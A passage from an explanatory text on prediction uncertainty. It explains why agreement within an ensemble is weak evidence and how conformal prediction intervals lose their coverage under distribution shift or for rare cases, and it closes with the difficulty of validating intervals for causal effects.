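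The warning covers only the errors that the models don't share. Suppose each model's error has variance σ² and the errors of any two models have a correlation of ρ. The average of M models then has an error variance of

$$\rho\sigma^2 + \frac{(1-\rho)\sigma^2}{M},$$

while the variance among their predictions is about (1 − ρ)σ². With σ = 1, ρ = 0.75 and ten models, the predictions have a standard deviation of 0.5, but the typical error of their average is 0.88. More models would barely reduce it.

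Disagreement among the models in an ensemble is a good reason to distrust a prediction, but agreement is a much weaker reason to trust it, because the models may share the same error. Ten pendulum models trained on swings under 10 degrees may all learn that the period is constant, and they would then all be wrong by the same amount at 90 degrees. Something similar happened with the forecasts of Hurricane Lee from the model trained without strong storms. An ensemble is more informative if its members have different inductive biases, for example if one of them contains the pendulum equation.

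### Intervals and what they assume

*Conformal prediction* turns a model's past errors into an interval for its next prediction. Set aside 99 cases that the model has not learned from, and sort the absolute errors of its predictions for them. The 90th smallest error, q, gives the interval

$$[\hat y - q,\ \hat y + q]$$

around a new prediction ŷ. If the new case comes from the same source as the 99, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so the interval contains the true value at least 90% of the time. The model may be badly wrong about the mechanism, and the errors need not follow a bell curve. A poor model simply gets a wide interval. The cost is a supply of labelled cases that nobody uses for training.

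The assumption about the source matters a great deal. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so that q is about 1.645. The users then move the model to a new hospital, where the errors have a standard deviation of 2. An interval of ±1.645 is now only ±0.82 standard deviations wide, and it covers

$$P(|Z| < 0.82) \approx 0.59,$$

where Z is a standard bell-curve variable. The label still reads 90%, but about two in five true values lie outside the interval. Restoring the coverage would take an interval of ±3.29, and the users can learn this only from labelled cases at the new hospital.

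Even without distribution shift, coverage can also fail for the cases that matter most. Intervals that cover 94% of ordinary storms and 54% of the most intense tenth still cover 90% overall. Calibrating the intervals separately for intense storms would fix this, if there are enough of those storms.

Statisticians have adapted the method to some kinds of shift. If only the mix of familiar inputs changes, they can give more weight to past cases that resemble the new ones. This requires a good estimate of how the mix has changed, and it can't help with new kinds of input or a changed mechanism. Another version widens the interval after each miss and narrows it after each success. It can adjust to a changed mechanism, but only after some misses, and only if outcomes arrive quickly. That makes it better suited to daily weather forecasts than to cancer prognoses, which may take five years to check.

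Causal effects are harder to check because nobody can see one patient's outcome both with and without the treatment, so there are no errors to sort. Balazadeh and colleagues describe CausalPFN's uncertainty estimates as calibrated, but checking that claim for individual effects requires simulated outcomes. *Unit-level aggregation breaks coverage in causal foundation models* (2026) runs such a check on six benchmarks and reports that CausalPFN's intervals lose their stated coverage when its results are aggregated in one particular way. Those benchmarks contain no hidden confounders. In real hospital records, a hidden confounder could shift the whole interval away from the true effect, and adding more records would narrow the interval without correcting the shift.
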